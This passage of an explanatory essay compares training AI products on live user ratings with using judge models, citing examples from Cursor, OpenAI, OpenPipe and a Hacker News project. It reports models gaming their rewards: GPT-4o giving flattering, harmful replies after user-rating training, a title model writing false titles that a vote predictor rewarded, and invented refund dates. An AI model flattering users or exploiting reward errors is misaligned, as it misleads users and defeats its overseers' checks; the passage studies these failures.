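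User behaviour comes from the people the product is for, in situations that no simulator fully reproduces. It is also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches of it to make progress. Cursor can collect those more easily than a small shop can. A shop with 1,000 support chats a week, 3% of them rated, collects 30 ratings a week. At that rate, it would need about 15 years to gather ratings for the 24,000 runs in one of Agrawal and colleagues' GRPO experiments.

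Training on live users also exposes them to the exploits. GPT-4o's users received harmful replies before OpenAI knew how serious the problem was, whereas no reader had to see the false titles that the Hacker News model began writing.

How reliably users grade a response depends on which faults they can notice at the time. A programmer can usually tell that an edit has broken the program, but the kettle customer cannot know that the refund date is invented, and someone asking for advice may not recognise flattery. A judge with access to the tool results could catch the invented date if instructed to check for it.

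This makes it sensible to combine the two, but only Corbitt, describing the Hacker News project, clearly reports that it helped. The judge in that project caught false titles that a model that predicted readers' votes had rewarded. Corbitt gives no measurements, however, and the project was not a live product. Cursor trains Composer on user responses and uses separate tests to block bad versions, but it has not published a comparison of results with and without those tests. At OpenAI, adding user ratings to an existing mixture of rewards probably made the model worse.

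Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenPipe ran 15 training jobs while adjusting ART·E's settings, and a team whose runs all failed would have little reason to write about them. OpenPipe released its code, data and model, so others can check its judge. Cursor gives only a simplified version of Tab's reward and no formula for Composer's, and Intercom's announcement does not describe a reward. Outsiders therefore cannot test whether those products exploit reward errors the companies have not noticed.
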